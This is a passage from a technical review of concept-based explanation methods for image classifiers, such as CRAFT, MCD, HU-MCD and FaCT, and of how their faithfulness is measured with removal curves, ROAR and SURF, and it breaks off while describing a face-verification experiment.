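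CRAFT starts from the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes rectangular crops of these images, which fill the input without padding, and averages their activations over positions before applying NMF. The method assumes that activations are non-negative and that a concept fits in a crop. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into finer ones.

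CRAFT also replaces TCAV with the *total Sobol index*. The software multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. The index for concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{E\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{j},\; j \ne i)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other multiplier is fixed. Unlike TCAV, the Sobol index accounts for the size of a concept's effect and for interactions between concepts. When Fel and colleagues removed or added concepts in order of importance, the output changed faster with Sobol indices than with TCAV scores. They did this by changing entries of $U$, so the test needs no grey filler, but it relies on $UW$ being a good substitute for the real activations.

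### Local importance within a global dictionary

A method can build its dictionary from many pictures and still calculate each concept's importance for a single picture. If the class output in the zebra example is the first channel plus 0.2 times the second, a full amount of stripes contributes 2 to the output and a full amount of grass contributes 0.6.

| Picture | Stripes | Grass | Class output |
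|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.40 | 1.73 |

*Contribution of each concept in the invented example.*

Stripes rank first for the class, but grass ranks first in the second picture. Both rankings use the same dictionary of concepts, so the concepts can be global while the importance scores are local.

Fel and colleagues (2023) adapt attribution methods to score concepts instead of pixels. They prove that in the last layer, ranking concepts by their contribution to the model's output for a picture gives the best possible result when one removes or adds them in concept space. Four attribution methods produce this ranking, including integrated gradients and *occlusion*, which removes one concept at a time. The plain gradient used in TCAV does not, because it does not account for how much of the concept a picture contains.

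They then summarise the local scores for a class with two numbers. *Prevalence* is the share of pictures in which a concept is the most important one, and *reliability* is the network's accuracy on those pictures. For lemons, peel texture was the top concept in 90% of pictures. A pile of round yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. Prevalence is a cruder voting rule than Borda count because it ignores all ranks below first. In the earlier ten-image example, glasses would have a prevalence of 20% and the nose 0%.

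Local scores also help explain misclassifications. One network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed this mainly to two concepts from the shovel class, dirt and the ski trousers of people clearing snow. However, CRAFT can only use concepts in its dictionary, so if the network also responded to something that rarely appears in shovel pictures, CRAFT would have no concept for it.

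The CRAFT paper compares its method with local methods. Participants saw pictures with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted the network's answers on new pictures. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
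| Occlusion heatmaps | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, global concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with local concept maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Concepts from many images did not help by themselves. ACE did worse than occlusion on all three tasks, and CRAFT's global concepts did about as well as the best heatmaps on the first two. CRAFT was clearly better only on the husky and wolf task, and only when participants also saw where each concept appeared in individual pictures. The comparison somewhat favors heatmaps because it uses the best of six heatmap methods for each task. On the fox task, participants did no better with any explanation than without one. The study did not include LIME or KernelSHAP, and it measured what people learned from a display, which depends on more than whether the method found the right concepts.

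### Concepts with more than one direction

ACE, ICE and CRAFT represent a concept by a single pattern of activations. MCD uses a *subspace*, a set of directions and all their combinations, so one concept can cover several variants of fur or car window. It clusters the activation vectors from individual positions with an algorithm that groups vectors so that each can be written as a combination of a few others in its cluster. PCA then finds the main directions of each cluster.

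MCD assigns whatever the concepts leave out to a remainder. In the last layer, the class output splits exactly into

$$\text{output} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k + r_{\text{remainder}} + \text{constant}$$

where $r_l$ is the contribution of concept $l$ to that picture. This fixes a weakness of ACE, which doesn't show how much it missed. Vielhaben and colleagues also define a *completeness* score for the class, $\eta = 1 - |w_\perp|^2/|w|^2$, where $w$ is the vector of weights that the last layer uses for the class and $w_\perp$ is the part outside all the concepts. ConceptSHAP had earlier measured completeness by how well the concepts preserve the network's accuracy. The exact split requires a layer followed only by linear operations, which in most networks means the last one.

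To reach a completeness of 0.5, MCD needed 4.8 concepts per class on average, and ICE needed 147. These counts overstate MCD's advantage because its concepts had 44 dimensions on average, so 4.8 of them use about 210 directions, more than ICE's 147. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single subspace could reach any completeness if it were large enough. They also ran ICE with PCA, which makes the concepts orthogonal, instead of NMF. For a golden retriever, that version put nearly all the contribution into one concept, while MCD separated the head from the fur.

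The number of concepts needed also depends on the network. Five MCD concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 for one ResNet-50 and 0.49 for another that was trained differently.

### HU-MCD's comparison with ACE and MCD

MCD's concepts appear as blocky areas on a coarse grid, and people find them hard to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) addresses this with HU-MCD, which clusters segments from SAM. It passes each segment's mask through the network along with the picture and discards activations that come only from hidden pixels, so those pixels don't need a filler. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per picture. The rest of the method follows MCD, including the exact split of the output.

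Grobrügge and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes, using 400 training pictures per class to build HU-MCD's concepts. In their user study, 41 people each answered 15 questions, five per method. Each question showed a picture with one highlighted concept and five sets of examples from the same class, and participants picked the set or sets that matched.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
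|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts that participants found recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and given a distinct description | 61% | 38% | 38% |

*Random choice of a single set would give 20% correct matches.*

HU-MCD's lead in matching is large and statistically significant. ACE's 43% is far below the 99% in its own study, probably because this task was harder. Participants had to distinguish five concepts of the same class, and duplicates such as three kinds of ocean are hard to tell apart. MCD may have been at a disadvantage because the study required at least five concepts per class, while MCD's own criterion can stop at fewer. SAM's clean outlines may also have helped HU-MCD, as in the earlier user studies. The study supports the claim that HU-MCD's concepts are understandable but provides little evidence about whether they are the important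 ones.

Grobrügge and colleagues removed concepts from 500 validation images in order of importance (removal), or revealed them in that order on a masked image (insertion), and plotted accuracy against the share of hidden pixels. HU-MCD beat ACE in both tests, and ACE's accuracy on insertion was close to chance. HU-MCD also beat MCD on removal, but the gap was narrower on insertion, where its accuracy was better than or similar to MCD's.

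The comparison with ACE is seriously confounded because HU-MCD and MCD ordered the concepts by their contribution to each picture, whereas ACE used one order for the whole class, based on TCAV. If the scores are accurate, giving each picture its own order works at least as well as sharing one. ACE's poor result could therefore reflect its concepts, TCAV or the shared order. Vielhaben and colleagues' own removal test, in which MCD also did best, has the same problem. Scoring ACE's concepts by their effect on each picture would distinguish between these explanations.

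The comparison between HU-MCD and MCD is fairer because both used local scores, although their segments, masking and number of clusters all differed. The tests also excluded concepts present in fewer than 75% of the images, which keeps the averages comparable but means neither curve measures how well the methods handle a rare shortcut.

### Dictionaries for all classes

*Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) builds a single concept dictionary for all of ImageNet, which can reveal patterns shared between classes, such as zebras and tigers, that a dictionary built from zebra pictures alone would miss. The method takes one activation vector from each of 50,000 pictures. It samples the vector's position with probability proportional to that position's contribution to the output, because uniformly random positions would mostly show background. One resulting concept is a round shape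 that appears in both birds' heads and a girl's head.

They tried sparse autoencoders but preferred a version of k-means that repeatedly splits clusters in two, reasoning that background vectors lie close together while important ones, such as those for a beak, are more spread out. They use eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so they extract 16,384 concepts from 50,000 vectors, or about three vectors per concept. Some concepts may therefore represent little more than a few particular pictures.

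Sparse autoencoders, like the one in the GPT-2 study, learn a dictionary together with a small network that calculates the amounts of each concept:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(Ea), \qquad a \approx uW$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $E$ is a table of learned weights. A common version keeps only the $K$ largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary can then hold thousands of concepts while each position uses only a few. The concepts can be finer than those from 25 clusters, and they can be mixed in ways that k-means cannot represent. The method assumes that the network's activations are sums of a few patterns, and anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from the explanation.

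*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes the autoencoder part of the network. Later layers receive only the reconstructed activations, so the output depends entirely on the concepts in the dictionary. The other layers are *B-cos* layers, whose output for any given picture is an exact weighted sum of their input, with weights that differ between pictures. The contributions of the concepts therefore add up to the class output, even for early layers, where MCD has no exact split. In one picture, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the output for "school bus".

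The dictionary holds 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with 8 to 32 active at each position. Adding the autoencoder lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. Because classes share concepts, FaCT can compare two classes directly. For a basketball picture that the network labelled "volleyball", the basketball and volleyball outputs both drew on concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also removed concepts in order of their contributions, and the output fell faster than when the order came from Sobol indices or plain gradients. In one layer, a few concepts contributed to every decision, and removing them made accuracy collapse. When those concepts were kept, the contributions still gave the better order. The removal test matters because contributions that sum exactly to the output can still rank concepts wrongly. Removing one concept changes the weights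 on the others, so the output need not fall by the amount of that concept's contribution.

FaCT replaces the network to avoid explanations that only approximate it, so someone who wants to explain an existing face verification system would have to rebuild that system first.

### What these dictionaries find and miss

A dictionary allows several concepts to be active at one position, so it can separate the colour, shape and texture of a bird's wing, which a fixed region combines into one score. It can also recognise a part wherever it appears, such as a watermark that is in different corners of different photographs. Even the sepia tone could become a concept, because every crop of a sepia photograph shows it.

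Rare concepts are harder to find. NMF minimises the total error over all pieces, so a pattern in 2% of them, such as a watermark, has little influence on a small dictionary, even if it decides the output whenever it appears. Larger dictionaries can represent rare patterns, but someone still has to find the watermark among 16,384 concepts. Scoring concepts on individual pictures can help, because the watermark would rank high in pictures where it affects the output.

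Results also change with the number of concepts. ACE and CRAFT use 25 per class, and ICE uses ten. The instability figures above don't measure this effect, because they come from repeating the extraction on different pictures. Suppose the ocean contributes 0.6 to the output in every picture of a ship, and the funnel contributes 0.3. A single ocean concept ranks first on average. If the method splits it into wavy, calm and shiny ocean, each found in a third of the pictures, each averages 0.2 across all the pictures and the funnel ranks first. Within each picture, one of the ocean concepts still ranks first.

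## How the recovery of important concepts is measured

Nobody knows the correct ranking of concepts for an ordinary network, so researchers have to test rankings indirectly. Human judgements of what is important are a poor substitute for the correct ranking. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road around it. A test that rewards heatmaps for staying inside a hand-drawn box around the car would penalise a correct explanation of that network. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out that a heatmap covering the whole of a handwritten 3 looks sensible but doesn't show what distinguishes the digit from an 8. Both papers therefore test explanations against the network's own outputs.

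### Removal and insertion curves

A removal curve plots the model's output against the share of the picture removed. To draw it, one replaces all the regions with a filler, one at a time from most to least important, and records the output after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly, so the area under the curve, called the deletion score, is small. For the insertion score, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred picture and restore the most important pixels first.

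The zebra example shows how much the comparison between KernelSHAP and LIME depends on how the drop in the model's output is summarized. The output is 0.77, of which 0.60 comes from stripes being visible in at least one of regions A, B and C, and 0.17 comes from grass in region D. KernelSHAP ranks the striped regions first (A, B, C, D), while LIME ranks the grass first (D, A, B, C). When regions are removed one at a time, the total drop after each removal is 0, 0, 0.60 and 0.77 in KernelSHAP's order, and 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.77 in LIME's.

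| Order | Drop after one removal | Average drop, removal | Average output, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (KernelSHAP) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| D, A, B, C (LIME) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| A, D, B, C | 0 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Random order, on average | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

*Averages over the four steps. Higher is better in every column.*

KernelSHAP scores better than LIME over the whole removal curve, but LIME scores better if the test stops after one region. On insertion, both score worse than a random order. The best insertion order shows one striped region and then the grass, because a second striped region adds nothing to the output. That order is worse than random on removal, because the output loses the 0.60 only after all three striped regions are removed. No order is best on both tests, even though the example has no noise and the filler works perfectly.

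An area means little without a random order to compare it with. An average drop of 0.34, for example, is only 0.05 more than the 0.29 expected by chance. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on networks that detect AI-generated pictures, but notes that several methods do beat a random baseline on object classification. Success on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

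Real heatmaps show the same conflict between deletion and insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion, while more spread-out maps did better on insertion because they brought in useful secondary information. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), LIME scored 0.34 on insertion for ImageNet photographs, ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.28. The order reversed on deletion, where lower is better, with layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.014 and LIME at 0.051, so which method looks better depends on the test.

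Some studies remove the most important pixels first, repeat the test with the least important first, and measure the signed area between the two curves. With a single filler, the second curve is the insertion curve read backwards. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses this measure on 1,000 images. The expected area for a random order is zero, which makes the result easier to interpret. In the zebra example, the area is 0.02 for KernelSHAP's order and −0.02 for LIME's.

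### Testing one ranking on many images

A shared ranking needs an additional rule because some of its concepts will be absent from some images. In the ten photographs of faces, two people wear glasses. If the effects of the parts are additive, the mean absolute score ranks glasses first, then the mouth, then the nose, while Borda count ranks the mouth first, then the nose, then glasses.

If every photograph follows the shared order and an absent part counts as a step with no effect, the average drop is 0.26 for the first ranking, which averages scores, and 0.19 for Borda count's, which counts votes. But Borda count's ranking does better in eight of the ten photographs, with a drop of 0.13 against 0.08, because the first ranking starts with glasses, which those eight photographs don't contain. The first ranking therefore wins if the test averages the curves, while Borda count's wins if the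 test counts the photographs in which each ranking does better. If the test skips absent parts, the two rankings tie in those eight photographs and the first one wins overall.

A fair comparison between local and global methods therefore requires fixing this rule in advance and stating whether the global method may adapt its order to each picture, as HU-MCD and MCD could when compared with ACE.

### What removal does to a picture

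A removal curve assumes that the filler deletes a region and changes nothing else. But the filler may leave some of the concept behind or add something new, and the altered picture may be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the network's training images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that when performance drops, it is hard to tell whether the missing pixels mattered or the network was reacting to a strange input. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) mentions a picture whose classification changed after about 4% of its pixels were hidden, and either explanation could account for that change.

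Petsiuk and colleagues recognised that if an oval region is revealed on a plain canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges around the revealed parts. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good network can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the insertion and deletion scores differ in filler as well as direction.

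Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the filler matters. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and computed deletion scores with different fillers, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the filler, so someone could often have made a particular method win by choosing a filler that suited it.

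Even in a linear model, the choice of filler can change which pixel matters more. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel matters more. Both rankings are correct because they measure the effects of different changes to the picture. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the zero filler makes occlusion and integrated gradients optimal, while added noise makes plain gradients optimal.

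Insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues argue that this steadiness is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were out-of-distribution for the network, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures close to normal ones. Insertion starts from an unnatural image and gives the highest score to whichever method makes it look natural soonest. The ranking could therefore be the same with every filler without showing which regions matter in an ordinary photograph.

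They also looked for a filler that removes information without producing strange pictures. They measured strangeness as the distance between a picture's activations and those of its nearest neighbour among normal images. No existing filler did well on both counts, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger pictures. Even a picture made entirely of filler often led the network to predict some class confidently.

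Their own filler is an image optimised so that the activations just before the last layer are zero. It gave a better trade-off than the others, but this doesn't prove that the test ranks explanation methods correctly with this filler, since nobody had a true ranking for comparison. Until someone finds a filler that clearly works, it seems best to repeat the test with several. *MambaLIFT* chose mean colour as its main filler in advance and then repeated the test with blur.

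The objection also applies to LIME and KernelSHAP explanations, because both methods calculate their scores from pictures with hidden regions. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that hides a model's reliance on undesirable features by making the model behave differently on unrealistic inputs. If an explanation and a removal test use the same unrealistic inputs, they could agree and both be wrong about ordinary photographs.

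### Inpainting, masking and retraining

Inpainting fills the gaps with generated content, as LIME-G does, which makes the altered picture look more natural. But it tends to replace grass with more grass, so it will probably replace snow with more snow. When the test removes the dog, the generative model may paint snow there too, which would add evidence for the husky classifier that relies on snow. Picard and colleagues conclude that inpainting suits only networks that don't rely on the background, but a test of explanations shouldn't have to assume this about the network.

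*Explaining AI-Image Detection* describes replacing a region of an image with the same region of a paired source image, which avoids guessing what to fill it with. This works for an edited photograph whose original is available, but most photographs have no paired image.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, change a concept instead of a region. They combine a causal model, which determines what else should change along with the concept, with an image generator that draws the result. The score is the *probability of sufficiency*:

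$$P\bigl(\hat y_{\text{do}(z=1)} = 1 \mid z = 0,\; \hat y = 0\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the concept and $\hat y$ is the classifier's answer. The formula gives the probability that adding the concept would change the answer to yes, in cases where the concept is absent and the answer is no. Bjøru and colleagues built a proof of concept for classifiers of celebrity faces. The method can handle concepts that don't fill a fixed region. But people have to supply the list of concepts, and a wrong causal model or a poor generator would make the scores wrong.

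Masking inside the network, as in HU-MCD's test, avoids the need to choose a filler. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, make removal somewhat easier to define because one can leave patches out. But the network still receives an incomplete image, and the outline of the gap may carry information. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings were also unstable for transformers with ordinary fillers.

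*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures its accuracy. It repeats the training five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels removed, to average out chance differences between networks. Since the new network was trained on altered pictures, they aren't unfamiliar to it, and a fall in accuracy probably means that the removed pixels were informative. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been uninformative, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

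ROAR has the same drawback as NormLIME's retraining test. It scores new models, which, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, reveals more about the dataset than about the original network. If a ranking correctly puts snow first for the husky classifier, a network retrained without snow could still learn to recognise the animals and remain accurate, and ROAR would then give the correct ranking a poor score.

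A retrained network can also classify images by the shape of the removed region. For example, if an explanation always marks the animal, removing those pixels leaves an animal-shaped gap. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem and a proposed remedy called ROAD, which fills gaps by blending neighbouring pixels and adding noise to make the edges harder to detect.

Results from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) suggest another bias. On the small images of CIFAR-10, removing the pixels ranked highest by DeepSHAP (a SHAP method for neural networks), integrated gradients or one other method had no effect on accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods with smoother maps did much better, and the paper's own method did about as well as the best ones after its maps were smoothed. One likely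 reason is that scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours. A method that marks isolated pixels can therefore do badly on ROAR even if those pixels are in the right places.

### How well an explanation reproduces the output

Another kind of test measures how closely an explanation reproduces the network's outputs. LIME and KernelSHAP each fit a linear surrogate, whose predictions can be compared with the network's outputs on altered pictures. The result depends on which pictures the test includes.

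In the zebra example, when all 16 masks count equally, the surrogate from LIME with equal weights has a typical error of 0.15 and KernelSHAP's has one of 0.27. KernelSHAP's error is higher than the 0.22 that would come from always predicting the average output. But KernelSHAP's surrogate, unlike LIME's, is exact on the full picture and the empty one. Each surrogate fits best on the masks that its own kernel emphasises, so comparing their fit can't show which kernel is better.

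A more flexible surrogate fits better but is harder to interpret. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) hid regions of retinal photographs and predicted how the response to a medical concept would change. Their best surrogate, built with XGBoost, accounted for about 85% of the variation. XGBoost combines many decision trees, so a person can't easily follow how it arrives at a prediction. The good fit shows that the responses can be predicted from which regions are hidden, but a short list of region scores might predict them much less well.

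Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), propose *Surrogate Faithfulness*, or SURF, to prevent this problem for concept methods. SURF allows only a weighted sum. If $u_{ik}$ is the amount of concept $k$ that a method finds in a picture when explaining class $i$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the importance it assigns to that concept, the surrogate predicts

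$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,u_{ik}$$

This has the same form as the network's last layer. SURF has no trainable weights, so any information in the prediction has to come from the explanation. It compares the predictions with the network's in two ways, over $N$ pictures and $C$ classes:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n,i} |y_{ni} - \hat y_{ni}|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n,i} |p_{ni} - \hat p_{ni}|$$

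The first uses logits, the class outputs before conversion to probabilities, and the second uses the probabilities $p$. Both cover all classes because a surrogate can pick the same top class as the network and still give very different outputs. For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the surrogate gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, they agree on the top class, but the probability error is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

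### Checking the measures with random explanations

A measure of faithfulness should give worse scores to worse explanations. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the object categories in Caltech-101, using three explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation consisted of the directions and importances from the network's last layer. The second had the same directions but random importances, and the third had random directions and importances.

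SURF was compared with two earlier measures. The measure from the ICE paper rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes the rebuilt activations through the original last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network, with about a million weights, to rebuild the activations.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
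| ConceptSHAP, same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| ICE, probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP, probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

*Averages over ten runs. For the probability error, lower is better.*

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it still gives 100% when they are random. It can distinguish good concept directions from random ones, but it can't show whether a method has identified the *important* concepts.

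ConceptSHAP's result is stranger, since agreement rose from 9.0% to 97.6% when the explanation became fully random. A trained surrogate can probably learn to predict the class from almost any input, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the concepts are good. The average logit error also rose, from 1.97 to 168, so the surrogate found the right class while getting the outputs badly wrong. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it to minimise a different error, agreement stayed at about 6% in all three cases, so this version also fails the check.

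SURF passes, but part of the check is easy for it, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate and is therefore guaranteed an error of zero. The check also reveals a weakness in SURF. When the directions were right but the importances were random, the surrogate agreed with the network on the top class 97.5% of the time, but its probability error was 0.862, almost as high as for pure noise. The random importances were probably too small, which would make the classes look almost equally likely.

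SURF is therefore sensitive to the overall size of the importances. Halving all of them would leave the ranking of concepts unchanged but could greatly increase the error. This sensitivity makes sense if an explanation is supposed to predict the output, but it is a drawback when comparing rankings.

### SURF's ranking of concept methods

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The only one not yet introduced is CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition, a technique closely related to PCA.

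| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

*Lower is better for both errors.*

The sparse autoencoder's lead is large on both errors, but MCD had a lower logit error (2.83 versus 3.16) on a network that predicts attributes of celebrity faces. Only CDISCO and the autoencoder could be tested on a vision transformer that estimates age from a face. Their predictions differed from the network's by 32.6 and 3.67 years on average, respectively. In the supplement to an earlier version, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) report that the network's own age estimates were wrong by 5.14 years on average, so an explanation error of 3.67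 years is substantial.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. That is fair if an explanation has to reproduce every output, but the lower half of the table needs careful reading. CRAFT had a logit error of 3.19, about the same as the 3.17 of a fully random explanation. Yet it matched the top class in 90.6% of pictures, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation, so it clearly captures something that the logit error does not measure. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which were not designed to be multiplied by the amount of a concept.

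Having to reproduce all classes also puts some methods at a disadvantage. CRAFT and ICE learn the concepts for "zebra" from zebra pictures alone, but SURF uses those concepts to predict the zebra output for pictures of chairs and aeroplanes, which the methods never had to represent. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the large errors. Another is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for part of the output with a remainder that users don't see, and SURF leaves out this remainder. Leaving it out seems right, since readers of the explanation can't use it either.

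Counting concepts favours MCD, as it did in MCD's own comparison with ICE, because each MCD concept can cover many directions. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse on at least one measure.

HU-MCD did better than MCD when both used few concepts, but fell behind when they used more. HU-MCD's own removal test had favoured HU-MCD, so the choice of measure and the number of concepts can each change which method appears more faithful.

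SURF can't be used to compare global-aware methods with local ones. It works only on the last layer and requires concepts that are directions or subspaces in that layer, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP score regions of an image. SURF could show that one concept dictionary is more faithful than another, but not that either is better than KernelSHAP.

### Why the measures disagree

Even with better fillers and surrogates, some measures would disagree because they test different claims. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's output after removing the chosen regions, and *sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only those regions. In the zebra example, removing the grass lowers the output by 0.17 and removing one striped region does not lower it, so the grass scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the grass lowers the output by 0.60 and keeping only one striped region lowers it by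 0.17, so the striped region scores better on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add a third measure, *infidelity*. If $\phi$ contains the attributions and $I$ is a change subtracted from the input $x$, infidelity is

$$E\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

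This measure is the average squared difference between the change in the model's output that the attributions predict and the change that actually occurs. The result depends on which changes to the input are tested. If the test removes one feature at a time, the attributions that score best are the drops in output caused by removing each feature alone.

Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three sets of attributions for the same output.

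| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first correctly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 by themselves. The second explanation's top two features produce the highest output by themselves, and removing the third's top two features lowers the output the most. Any two of the three measures rank at least one pair of explanations differently. Adding a feature never lowers the output in this model, so these differences don't depend on features cancelling each other out.

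This constructed case proves that the measures can conflict even without noise or a bad filler, but it can't show how often they conflict on photographs. The LIME scores on ImageNet suggest that they do conflict in practice, though differences between fillers may contribute.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until one specifies what the explanation is meant to show. They sort eight existing measures into three groups, according to whether the attributions should predict changes in the output, whether removing the chosen features should lower the output, or whether those features alone should keep it high. Someone who wants to know whether a face verification network still works when people wear masks needs a removal test for the mouth. Someone who suspects that a watermark alone can trigger the answer "horse" needs a sufficiency test, like the one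 with the watermarked Ferrari. A method could pass one of these tests and fail the other even if both measurements are correct.

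## The direct comparison on face verification

In *Found in Translation*, Doh and colleagues compare KernelSHAP, LIME and MAGE using the same networks, face parts and removal test. LIME did best, and they conclude that global-aware methods can be better at finding the face parts that matter to a network. The experiment extends a ranking they made a year earlier with KernelSHAP alone.

### The 2024 ranking

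In the 2024 paper, Doh and colleagues ranked 13 face parts using 200 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They studied two versions of FaceNet, one trained on CASIA-WebFace and the other on VGGFace2. KernelSHAP explains one output at a time, but FaceNet returns 512 numbers, so they computed each part's attribution for every number and summed the absolute values. They ranked the parts in each photograph by this sum, then merged the 200 rankings using Borda count.

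| Place | VGGFace2 network | CASIA-WebFace network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background | Background |
| 2 | Right cheek | Right eye |
| 3 | Mouth, left | Mouth, right |
| 4 | Right eye | Mouth, left |
| 5 | Mouth, right | Left eye |
| 6 | Nose, right | Right cheek |
| 7 | Forehead, right | Forehead, right |
| 8 | Left eye | Left cheek |

The two lists share seven of their eight entries, and both start with the background, meaning everything outside the facial landmarks, including any hair and ears that remain after cropping. The background may also rank first because it is large. Doh and colleagues note that larger areas influence the similarity score more. They correct for area when they draw maps for a pair of faces, but they describe no such correction for the ranking.

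In the VGGFace2 list, the right cheek ranks second, but the left cheek is oddly missing. Repeating the ranking on mirrored photographs would show whether this asymmetry comes from the network treating the two sides differently or from lighting and pose in the photographs.

The 2024 paper did not test whether removing the top parts affects the networks more than removing others. The 2025 paper added that test.

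### The 2025 experiment

For the new experiment, Doh and colleagues kept the two networks and used photographs from colour FERET, a collection that shows the same people in different sessions, poses and expressions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each face into parts. There are three versions: 13 broad parts, such as both eyes together; 13 parts that separate left from right; and 30 smaller parts.
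2. Score the parts of each photograph with KernelSHAP, LIME or MAGE.
3. Rank the parts within each photograph, and merge the rankings by Borda count into one ranking per method.
4. Take new photographs, hide the parts one after another in that order, and measure how much the output changes.

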